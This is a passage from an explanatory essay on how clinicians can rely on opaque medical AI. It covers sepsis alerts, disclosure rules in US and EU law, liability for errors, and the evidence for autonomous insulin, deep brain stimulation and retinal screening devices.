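Inspection was most useful for patterns that hold at many hospitals and become dangerous only when people use the model to change care. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that opaque models may need stronger test evidence than others, including results from several centres. Such results would have exposed the problems with Epic's first model, but a model that treats asthma as protective could pass at every centre. Researchers would have to let the model influence which patients stay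 in hospital to find that danger by testing, and some patients might die before the researchers noticed it.

### Who had to look

Developers noticed the asthma rule and the priest's visit, and academic researchers found the flaws in Epic's model and the X-ray networks using thousands of records. Bedside doctors did not discover any of these faults by studying the output for one patient. The nurses at Michigan came closest, but they noticed the number of alerts, not the reasons for them.

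Doctors also learn slowly from their own experience how accurate an alert is. Suppose one alert is correct 25% of the time and another 12% of the time. In ten flags, the better alert will be correct at most once about 24% of the time, and the worse one about 66%. So a doctor who has seen one correct flag in ten can't be confident which kind of alert she has. The Michigan researchers could be much more certain, because they had 6,971 hospital stays with an alert.

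Clinicians still have to take part in the inspection. The developers could see that the asthma rule was strange, but the doctors could explain it because they knew how hospitals treated these patients. Without them, an engineer might have deleted the rule as a random error and not looked for other groups with the same problem. The failures are therefore a much stronger reason to show the processing to a few clinicians who work with the developers or auditors than to show it to every doctor who receives an alert.

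### Warnings for unfamiliar patients

Software can make some of these checks automatically. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed and tested on records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems. COMPOSER marks a patient as "indeterminate" instead of giving a score when her data differ too much from its training data, for example because of errors, missing values or a change in the kind of patients a hospital sees.

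COMPOSER's name refers to conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with stored ones. A simple version might work as follows:

1. Developers set aside 999 patients like those in the training data and measure how unusual each one is, for instance by how far her values are from those of the most similar patients.
2. The software measures the new patient in the same way.
3. It counts how many of the 999 are at least as unusual as she is, and calculates:

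p = (number at least as unusual + 1) / (999 + 1)

If 19 of them are, then p = 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.05, the software would withhold her score.

With this cut-off, the software will withhold scores from about 5% of patients, or 50 in every 1,000, even if nothing has changed. If 2% of patients have sepsis and they are no more unusual than the others, one of those 50 will have sepsis. The real number would probably be higher, because very sick patients tend to have extreme values. Doctors would need to understand that "indeterminate" does not mean low risk.

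The hospital could also track how often the software withholds a score. If the share of patients marked indeterminate rose from 5% to 15% in a month, the staff in charge of the model would know something had changed before they knew which patients had sepsis. At Michigan in 2020, a rise like this might have alerted staff before the nurses complained.

Such warnings would not catch most of the failures in the table, because those models went wrong on familiar inputs. Asthma was an ordinary entry in the pneumonia records, and an X-ray with the usual marker looks like thousands of others. A warning also would not help a septic patient on beta blockers, whose values may resemble those of many healthier people. Wong and colleagues note that COMPOSER's published performance is generally higher than that of Epic's second version, but this comparison doesn't show how much the warnings contribute.

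### Whether doctors would use the information

Researchers found these failures by testing models, not doctors. Their work shows what a doctor could have inferred from the documentation, but not whether she would have read it or changed her decisions because of it. Abgrall and colleagues' list of what clinicians should know comes from a debate paper, so it is a proposal, not evidence that such knowledge improves decisions.

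The effect probably depends on how specific the information is. Of the 240 alerts from the intensive care unit, 160 were correct and 80 were false. Suppose a doctor reads that developers trained the alert on old records from other hospitals, so she becomes warier and ignores one alert in five, regardless of the patient. She now acts on 128 correct alerts and 64 false ones, so 67% of the alerts she acts on are correct, the same share as before.

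Now suppose the label says that the alert is often wrong for patients on dialysis, who account for 30 of the false alerts and five of the correct ones. If she ignores only those 35, she acts on 155 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 76% are correct. She could still harm the five septic patients on dialysis if she dismisses their alerts without examining them.

Researchers could test which of these effects disclosure has by showing doctors the same patients and scores with no documentation, with general facts about the training data, or with a specific limit. Some patients would have to fall outside the limit and others within it. If a warning about missing blood counts works as intended, doctors will disregard low scores for patients without a blood count and rely on the other scores as much as before. Another group could use software that hides the unreliable scores, to test whether it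 is better to tell doctors about a limit or to enforce it for them.

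## What the law requires developers to disclose, and who is liable for errors

Doctors can learn of a warning about dialysis patients or missing blood counts only if the developer discloses it. American and European law have both required some disclosure, mostly of the kind of information doctors would need to rely on a system without seeing how it works, such as its inputs, limits and training history.

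### Independent review in US law

In 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results.
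3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. Its developer intends it to let her "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

A system that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device, so the criterion is not a legal demand for full visibility. Developers can either help doctors judge each recommendation for themselves or accept device regulation. Someone who holds the Validation View could be content with an opaque alert regulated as a device, as long as the FDA required good enough tests.

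The criterion does not spell out what the "basis" of a recommendation is. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation. It recommends that developers tell professionals:

- what the software is for, and for which users and patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- the general method, which may be machine learning
- what data the developers relied on, so that a doctor can compare them with her own patients
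- the results of validation studies, including groups for whom accuracy varies or is unknown
- anything missing or unexpected in this patient's data

Nearly all of this guidance is compatible with giving clinicians only a limited view of how a system works. The FDA comes closest to the opposing view when it says that a doctor will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the software applied its logic to her patient. One of its examples is matching a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline, which a program built on guidelines can easily display. A random forest can't show its logic so simply, but the FDA does not recommend that doctors be able to trace the whole calculation.

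A doctor with all this information could judge how far to trust the software in general. It is less clear that she could review the basis for one patient's score, so the statute's wording seems to require more than the guidance does. The guidance is not binding, and a court might read the statute more strictly.

The sepsis alert would be a device in any case. The FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. By the same reasoning, a computerised points scale that warned of sepsis would be a device too, even though a doctor could redo its sum on paper. The FDA also expects people to over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have to act urgently, a tendency called automation bias. It therefore doesn't treat transparency as a protection unless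 doctors have time to use it.

The FDA has not defined "time-critical". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the new version moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but left the overall approach unchanged. One of the FDA's examples gives some idea of what it means by the term. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

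The FDA would also regulate that software if it used genetic variants whose relevance to the prediction nobody had established. Under the second criterion, well-understood and accepted sources must support the relevance of the inputs to a patient's care. Mary's network would fail this criterion because its inputs include coffee consumption and holidays in Italy. The criterion therefore limits unregulated software to familiar inputs, for which a bare list is most useful.

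Before the 2026 revision, software outside device regulation could offer only a list of treatment options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA will now also tolerate a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor who sees a single recommendation instead of a ranked list has to think of the alternatives herself, so she depends more on what the developer tells her about the basis for the recommendation.

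### A disclosure rule that lasted two years

A second US rule came closer to writing into law the view that clinicians can rely on a tool's inputs, limits and training history. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these covered, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, its accuracy, and plans for monitoring it.

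HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to read the attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The attributes included uses for which the tool was unsuitable. Duke expanded its Model Facts label to meet this rule. A doctor could have used such a label to find out whose records developers had used to train a sepsis alert, but not why the alert gave her patient a score of 74.

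According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the rule applied to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified software. So from the start, a hospital that bought an alert separately could not count on getting the information the rule required.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, to abolish the attributes, and it finalized the rule in October 2026. The final rule removes them for both predictive tools and tools based on published evidence (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

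ONC's main argument was that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the information (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). Nonalgorithmic gives two more reasons: compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on its whole proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Some commenters also argued that the information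 had always been mainly for the hospital staff who choose AI tools and check that they are safe, rather than for doctors.

ONC is probably right that few doctors opened the labels, but that is a weak reason to abolish them if hospital committees used them. The number of doctors who clicked on a link doesn't show whether committees did. A committee that knew Epic had trained its first sepsis model on billing codes would have had good reason to test the model before switching it on.

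Nonalgorithmic writes that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA review. That rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Providers learn little from complying with it about whether an alert catches sepsis. But under the Cures Act, a developer who tells doctors nothing about the basis of a recommendation can't meet the fourth criterion, so its product is a device. However, developers decide for themselves whether they meet the criterion, without having to ask the FDA first.

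Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the 31 attributes. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing this, and asking again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group may get what it wants, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can interpret the answers. Developers can also keep publishing the information voluntarily. ONC has suggested that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

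As an example of what records of use can show, the same article describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest brought the total to 84%. They therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong in all those cases, since designers may want such a system to pass every doubtful request to a person. But if doctors overruled a hospital's sepsis alert 58% of the time, the hospital would want to know why, and it could find out only if it recorded how often they did so.

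### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. This covers most software that helps diagnose or treat patients.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system in their work, often the hospital. The developer's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks, and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data and give relevant information about the training and testing data.

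The disclosures required by Article 13 are mostly facts about inputs, boundary conditions, training history and validation. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to describe. The hospital must still be able to interpret the output, however, and Article 13 doesn't settle whether interpreting a score of 74 means knowing how often patients with that score have sepsis or knowing why this patient got it.

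Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They can hardly know when to override it without some reason to doubt an output, but that reason could come from the patient's other records, such as a prescription for beta blockers. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

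Article 86 gives patients the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, and the main elements of those decisions. This provision is the closest to Holm's argument about Mary, but Mary probably couldn't use it, because it applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, and medical devices are usually high-risk under a different part. The annex does include systems that sort patients in emergencies, so a patient who waited hours because software gave her a low priority might have a claim. Even then, the hospital would have to explain the decision, but not every step of the model's calculation.

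An amendment to the Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices into a category to which most of these requirements would not apply directly. Until the high-risk rules take effect, the older EU law on medical devices governs what the instructions for these devices must contain.

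| Rule | Inputs, limits, training and testing | Explanation of one output | Scope and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act, fourth criterion | The FDA recommends disclosing them | The professional must be able to review the basis, but the FDA does not ask for a full trace | A condition for avoiding device regulation, in force |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Yes | No | Predictive tools in certified health records, until 28 December 2026 |
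| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, with some discretion about data | Only "where applicable" | Medical devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits | They must be able to interpret the output | Medical devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Mainly uses listed in the annex, such as emergency triage |

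None of these rules clearly gives a doctor the right to trace how a model got from one patient's data to its output. The Cures Act comes closest, but a developer who can't or won't explain a system may still sell it as a regulated device.

### What developers publish

Much of the information that disclosure is meant to give doctors is missing in practice. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most of the devices it authorises. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 AI devices on how many of 17 characteristics their public documents reported, and the average was 3.3. The documents gave no measure of accuracy for more than half of the devices, and no source for the training data for more than nine in ten. Devices that the FDA reviewed after it published guidelines in 2021 scored higher, but by less than one point.

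The study shows that a hospital couldn't compare two products from public documents alone, and that an outside researcher often couldn't check whether the patients in a device's training data resembled those on a particular ward. It doesn't show that regulators approved these devices without this information, because the FDA may have seen far more than it published. Manufacturers may also tell their customers more than they make public.

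*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) found that European documents were little better. It assessed 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which a device needs before it can be sold in the EU. The documents contained between 6.4% and 60.9% of the information on the researchers' list, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data and limits on use was among the most often missing. Fourteen radiology products are too few to represent the whole market, but a doctor would need this missing information under the limited-visibility position.

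Missing disclosures are a problem for the argument that doctors can rely on an opaque AI system's training history and boundary conditions. A doctor can't keep to the limits that London proposes if nobody has told her which patients the system was tested on.

### What doctors' organisations ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in June 2025 that calls for clinical AI tools to be explainable and to come with data on their safety and efficacy. A tool is explainable under the policy if physicians can access, interpret and act on the reasons for its outputs. The AMA also wants an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to decide whether a tool meets this standard, so that hospitals don't have to rely on the developer's claims.

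The AMA's policy sounds like Holm's Explanation View, but the AMA, like Cinà and colleagues, insists that explainability cannot replace clinical trials. An independent assessor would have to choose how to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and that choice could determine whether a heat map passed. The assessor would also have to decide whether a faithful explanation is good enough if it doesn't help doctors reject wrong outputs.

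The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, adopted its own statement in October 2025. The statement centers on keeping a "physician in the loop", so that a doctor with the authority to overrule an AI system remains responsible for the patient's care. Like the human review that the Geneva panel wanted, this is compatible with both positions. But a patient may also sue the doctor in the loop, who would then want explanations to protect herself as well as the patient.

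### What negligence law asks of a doctor

The details vary between countries, but a patient who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in her field, and that this caused the harm. In England, a doctor has a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, unless their practice does not stand up to logical analysis. A doctor is therefore not negligent merely because she followed a wrong output from an AI system, but a good validation study doesn't excuse her if any competent doctor would have noticed the error.

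Suppose the doctor gives the 71-year-old antibiotics because of the flag, and she has a severe allergic reaction but turns out to have had no infection. A court would probably ask whether a competent doctor would have started treatment, given the confusion, the cough and the raised lactate. If so, it would hardly matter that nobody could trace how the system produced the score. Now suppose the doctor dismisses the flag and the woman dies of sepsis. The court would probably ask a similar question, but the record now contains a correct warning, and her lawyers will ask why the doctor dismissed it.

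Documentation can help or harm the doctor in such a case. If the label warns that the alert is unreliable for patients on dialysis, and her patient was on dialysis, she has a good reason for disregarding the alert. If she followed it for that patient, the same label is evidence against her, even if she never opened it. A doctor worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer a short label with a few important warnings to a long one that she will be blamed for not reading.

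In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the law mostly protects doctors who provide standard care, whatever the AI recommended. A doctor's safest course is therefore to use AI to confirm what she already intended to do, but she would then get almost no benefit from it. Cabitza and colleagues found that clinicians often reject correct advice from AI, and fear of liability could give them another reason to do so.

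### How mock jurors judge doctors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether jurors would punish doctors for following unusual advice. The study gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case. An AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version.

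When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not protect her in the same way. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of doctors who follow AI than Price and colleagues' analysis suggests. Doctors also can't assume that always giving standard care will protect them from liability.

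In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions.

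The blame tended to be less severe when participants also learned how often the AI's warnings were false. This matters for the choice between the two positions because a false-alarm rate is a validation result. A lawyer defending the 71-year-old's doctor could tell the court that about four in ten of the alert's flags are wrong. That might help her more than a list of the measurements that raised the score, which could look like reasons she should have acted on.

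These experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together, and many claims never reach a jury. The results are better evidence of how ordinary people think about a doctor's blame than of how often doctors will lose in court.

### Responsibility without reasons

Some people think it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for an output she couldn't examine, because we normally blame people only for mistakes they could have known about and avoided. A doctor can't tell why an opaque alert produced a particular score, and often she can't tell that the score is wrong. If she is still answerable for the result, she carries a risk that other people created. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (2024) that this could happen to doctors whose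 hospitals expect them to take responsibility for AI recommendations.

Negligence law can already accommodate much of this argument. If a laboratory mistakenly reports a potassium level as normal, a court won't usually blame the doctor who believed it, unless something should have made her suspicious. The same reasoning would protect a doctor who followed a wrong AI score that no competent colleague would have questioned. Funer and colleagues describe two types of student. The type they call "the one controlling" is closer to the law, since she thinks a doctor is at fault only for errors the doctor should have noticed.

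The unfairness is more serious when a hospital makes a doctor responsible for checking outputs but doesn't give her the means to do it. The sepsis alert raised 459 flags among the 1,000 patients described earlier. If a full chart review takes ten minutes, checking them all would take about 77 hours. If a hospital requires doctors to verify every flag but doesn't set aside those hours, the policy mainly ensures that there is someone to blame for the errors. An explanation on the screen might even make the doctor's position worse, because a court could conclude that she had a chance to spot the mistake.

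The argument from fairness therefore entitles doctors to either a way to check the output or protection from blame. Seeing how the system works is one way to check, but it would be a poor one for a doctor who has no time to do it or can't tell from it whether the output is wrong. She might do better with a warning about dialysis patients and a rule that she won't be blamed for errors the warning doesn't cover.

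### Moving liability to developers and hospitals

If doctors can't detect an error, the law could place more of the liability on people who can. A developer can correct a fault for every patient at once, and it knows the most about how it made the model. The AMA has long argued that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent harm. A few developers of autonomous devices already accept liability for their products' errors, but most decision support leaves the final decision, and much of the legal risk, with a doctor.

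American law makes it hard for patients to hold the developer of a medical AI system liable. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a manufacturer can argue that it had to warn only the doctor, who was then responsible for using the device sensibly. The FDA requires the Sepsis ImmunoScore's label to carry a warning against using the score as the sole basis for determining sepsis. The warning is good medical advice, but the manufacturer can also cite it in its defense if a doctor relies on the score alone. Contracts between hospitals and developers may limit the developer's liability further.

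The EU has gone further towards making developers pay. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that a defect is likely. An opaque model may therefore be a greater legal risk for its manufacturer than for the doctor who used it.

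Making developers liable could lead them to design alerts that go off too often. If the maker of the sepsis alert had to pay for the 81 septic patients the alert missed but not for the 188 false flags, it could reduce its costs by lowering the threshold. The alert would then miss fewer patients but raise many more false flags, and doctors and patients would bear the consequences. Courts would need to treat excessive false alerts as a defect too, which is difficult because each one does only a little harm.

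Hospitals are a better target for liability when errors arise from how they use a system. The hospital decides which patients the alert runs on, where to set the threshold and whether anyone monitors the results. If it switches on the alert in intensive care despite the developer's warning, it is a more obvious party to blame than the developer or the doctor on duty. The end of the US disclosure rule makes it harder to divide liability this way, because a hospital that never obtained the developer's description of a model can't show that the model fell short of it.

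Someone may still need to trace the calculation after a patient has been harmed. An expert witness can spend weeks on a single case, rerunning the model with different inputs and comparing the patient with thousands of others. This requires the hospital and the developer to have kept the inputs, the output and the version of the software used. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but a patient might sue years after treatment.

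## Devices that act without a clinician checking each output

Some medical devices change a dose or an electric current many times a day, and others give a patient a result that no specialist reviews. The clinician decides beforehand who should use the device and how to set it up. After that, she relies on its inputs, its limits and the evidence behind it, because she isn't there when it acts.

### Automated insulin delivery

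People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, which damages organs over the years, while too much can make them lose consciousness within hours. An automated system adjusts the dose in a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes.
2. Software estimates where glucose is heading.
3. The software calculates a dose within set limits, and a pump delivers it.
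4. New readings show what happened, and the software calculates again.

The clinician sets some values in advance, such as the steady background dose (basal insulin) and how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. *Technology in the management of type 2 diabetes* explains that many systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to announce meals and start the mealtime dose.

One such system, Control-IQ, has a built-in limit on corrections. According to the manufacturer's announcement on Business Wire (2020), if the software predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL, it calculates the dose that would bring it down to 110. It then delivers only 60% of that dose, and does so at most once an hour. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the software predicts 230:

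full correction = (230 − 110) / 40 = 3 units

dose delivered = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units

If nothing else changed, this would bring her to about 158. New readings would show whether she needed more.

The FDA created a device category for controllers of this kind. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to identify the hazards themselves and show that their safeguards work, but it sets no maximum dose. In general, a controller may take readings only from sensors that meet a separate FDA standard, and may command only pumps designed for this use. It must stay safe when it loses its connection or receives data outside the specified range, and it must log its commands, alarms and malfunctions. The labelling must name any groups for whom the device is unsafe.

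The FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the same rule in December. The system shows one way to meet the rule's requirement about lost connections. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it gives no more than the preset basal insulin, according to an FDA clearance file republished by Innolitics. This limit works even if nobody notices the fault.

### Trials of insulin systems

An algorithm could reduce high glucose by giving more insulin, so a trial also has to measure how often glucose falls too low. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* measured both. Thirty-six adults with type 1 diabetes spent 12 days with automated delivery and 12 with an ordinary pump and a glucose sensor, in random order. Automation raised the time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61% to 69%, or by about two hours a day.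 It also cut the time below 70 from about 50 minutes a day to 23.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 adults in total. Automation increased the time blood glucose spent in the normal range by 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 27), or more than five hours a day.

Some patients who are hard to treat also benefit. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time with the system and 38% with their usual treatment. One patient had severe low blood sugar during the automated period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time. People who depend on a device also need a safe way to manage when it stops.

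Users seem to leave the automation on. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, found that the automation was active a median 94% of the time among 9,451 users. But they included only people with more than 12 months of data, so anyone who stopped using it early would be missing.

### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Surgeons treat some people with Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes that stimulate a small area deep in the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers a constant current, while an adaptive one adjusts the current. The adaptive device records beta-band power, the strength of a brain rhythm that falls when medication takes effect and rises as it wears off.

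*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes two ways of using this signal. In dual-threshold mode, the device slowly raises the current if beta power goes above an upper threshold and lowers it if beta power falls below a lower one. Single-threshold mode reacts faster, to shorten long bursts of beta activity. The clinician sets the thresholds and the range within which the current may vary. Several clinicians interviewed by Schopp and colleagues wanted hard limits of this kind.

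The evidence for adaptive deep brain stimulation is thinner than for insulin devices. ADAPT-PD was the first large home-based study of a commercial device, according to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. It assessed 68 people who already had conventional stimulators. Thirty tried both modes in random order, and 40 continued for about ten months. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* calls the results clinically meaningful but describes the comparisons as unblinded, so patients' expectations may have affected what they reported.

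A smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (2025), had mixed results. Its eight patients knew which mode they were using and rated their symptoms at home for two weeks on each. Well-being improved across the group, but only three patients improved significantly as individuals. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

Insulin software works from glucose, which is what clinicians want to control. Beta power is only a stand-in for the patient's symptoms, so a stimulator could keep it at the intended level and still leave the patient stiff or slow. Clinicians therefore have to check how the patient feels and moves as well as whether the loop is working.

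### Autonomous screening for eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. Its manufacturer now sells it as LumineticsCore.

Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each retina. Neural networks and other detectors look for signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) reports that the physician receives one of two results: the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs a referral, or she doesn't and should return in 12 months.

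*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and controlled access to the results. Expert readers determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. The table covers the 819 participants with complete results.

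| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| System detected it | 173 | 65 |
| System did not | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, after adjusting for its deliberate recruitment of some high-risk patients. Of the 238 positive results, 73% were correct. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had the disease, about half of the positive results would be correct.

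The FDA considered both false positives and missed cases tolerable. In its review, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the agency noted that a false positive leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case can usually be caught when the patient returns for screening, because the disease progresses slowly.

The system would probably repeat its errors if it tested the same patient again. When operators photographed 24 people ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. The system would therefore probably miss more than 1.6% of cases twice in a row, which is the rate expected if its errors were independent (0.128 × 0.128). A second test would help mainly if the disease had become easier to detect in the meantime. It often would have, since the system found every participant above a certain level of severity. Repeat testing also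 depends on patients coming back, and Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

### Image checks and eligible patients

A separate algorithm checks the photographs for focus, colour, exposure and field of view before the system gives a diagnosis. In the trial, operators with no experience of eye photography had four hours of training. If the images failed the check, the operators could try up to three times, then widen the pupils with drops and try again. About 65% of participants succeeded at the first attempt, and 96% eventually got a result.

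Ten of the 33 patients who never got a result had more than mild retinopathy, so the lack of a result does not rule out disease. The labelling requires the clinic to retest patients without a result immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

The system is only for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it can only be used with images from one model of camera. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The labelling warns that the system doesn't test for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. A doctor who tells a patient that her eyes are healthy because the result was negative is therefore claiming more than the result shows.

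A few makers of autonomous devices accept liability for their systems' errors. The list of eligible patients matters even more in these cases, because a clinic that ignores it may have to pay for a mistake itself.

### Results in a German hospital

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients admitted to a diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Of these patients, 63.4% received a diagnosis. Staff couldn't get images from 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of the other 26.1%.

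The hospital used no drops to widen pupils and didn't let staff retake rejected images, because the researchers wanted to imitate a busy clinic. The software gave a result for almost the same share of patients as in the American trial at the first attempt, which was 65%. The patients and one of the cameras differed, but the similarity suggests that the trial's 96% success rate depended a lot on retakes and drops. A hospital that buys the software without adopting the whole procedure shouldn't expect the published results.

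Results were missing more often for some groups of patients than for others. Staff failed to get images from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, and patients without a diagnosis were older on average. The image check kept the system from making diagnoses from inadequate images, but it left many of the people who most needed treatment without a result.

Among patients who received a diagnosis, the system overestimated severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%, compared with an eye specialist's examination. These figures are not comparable with the American trial's. The German version reported four grades, so grading a healthy eye as mildly diseased counted as an error, whereas the American version would correctly have returned a negative result. The hospital also tested children as young as eight and people who had already had laser treatment, and the American labelling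 excludes both groups.

Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that using the system for screening without strict monitoring remains complicated. Even a very accurate system might not save anyone's sight if patients who test positive never see a specialist. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence on AI for retinal images is still about diagnostic accuracy rather than patients' outcomes.

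### Why clinicians can rely on these devices

The table compares two of these systems with the invented sepsis alert.

| | Insulin delivery | Retinopathy screening | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep one measured quantity in range | Detect one disease in people without symptoms | Estimate the risk of a condition that no single test settles |
| Enforced limits | Caps on automatic corrections, approved sensors and pumps | No diagnosis from poor images | Few, unless the hospital adds them |
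| How errors show up | Later glucose readings | Specialist examination or later screening | Often unclear, because treatment changes what happens next |
| Time to correct an error | Usually minutes or hours | Usually months, with a slow disease | Hours, during which the patient may die |

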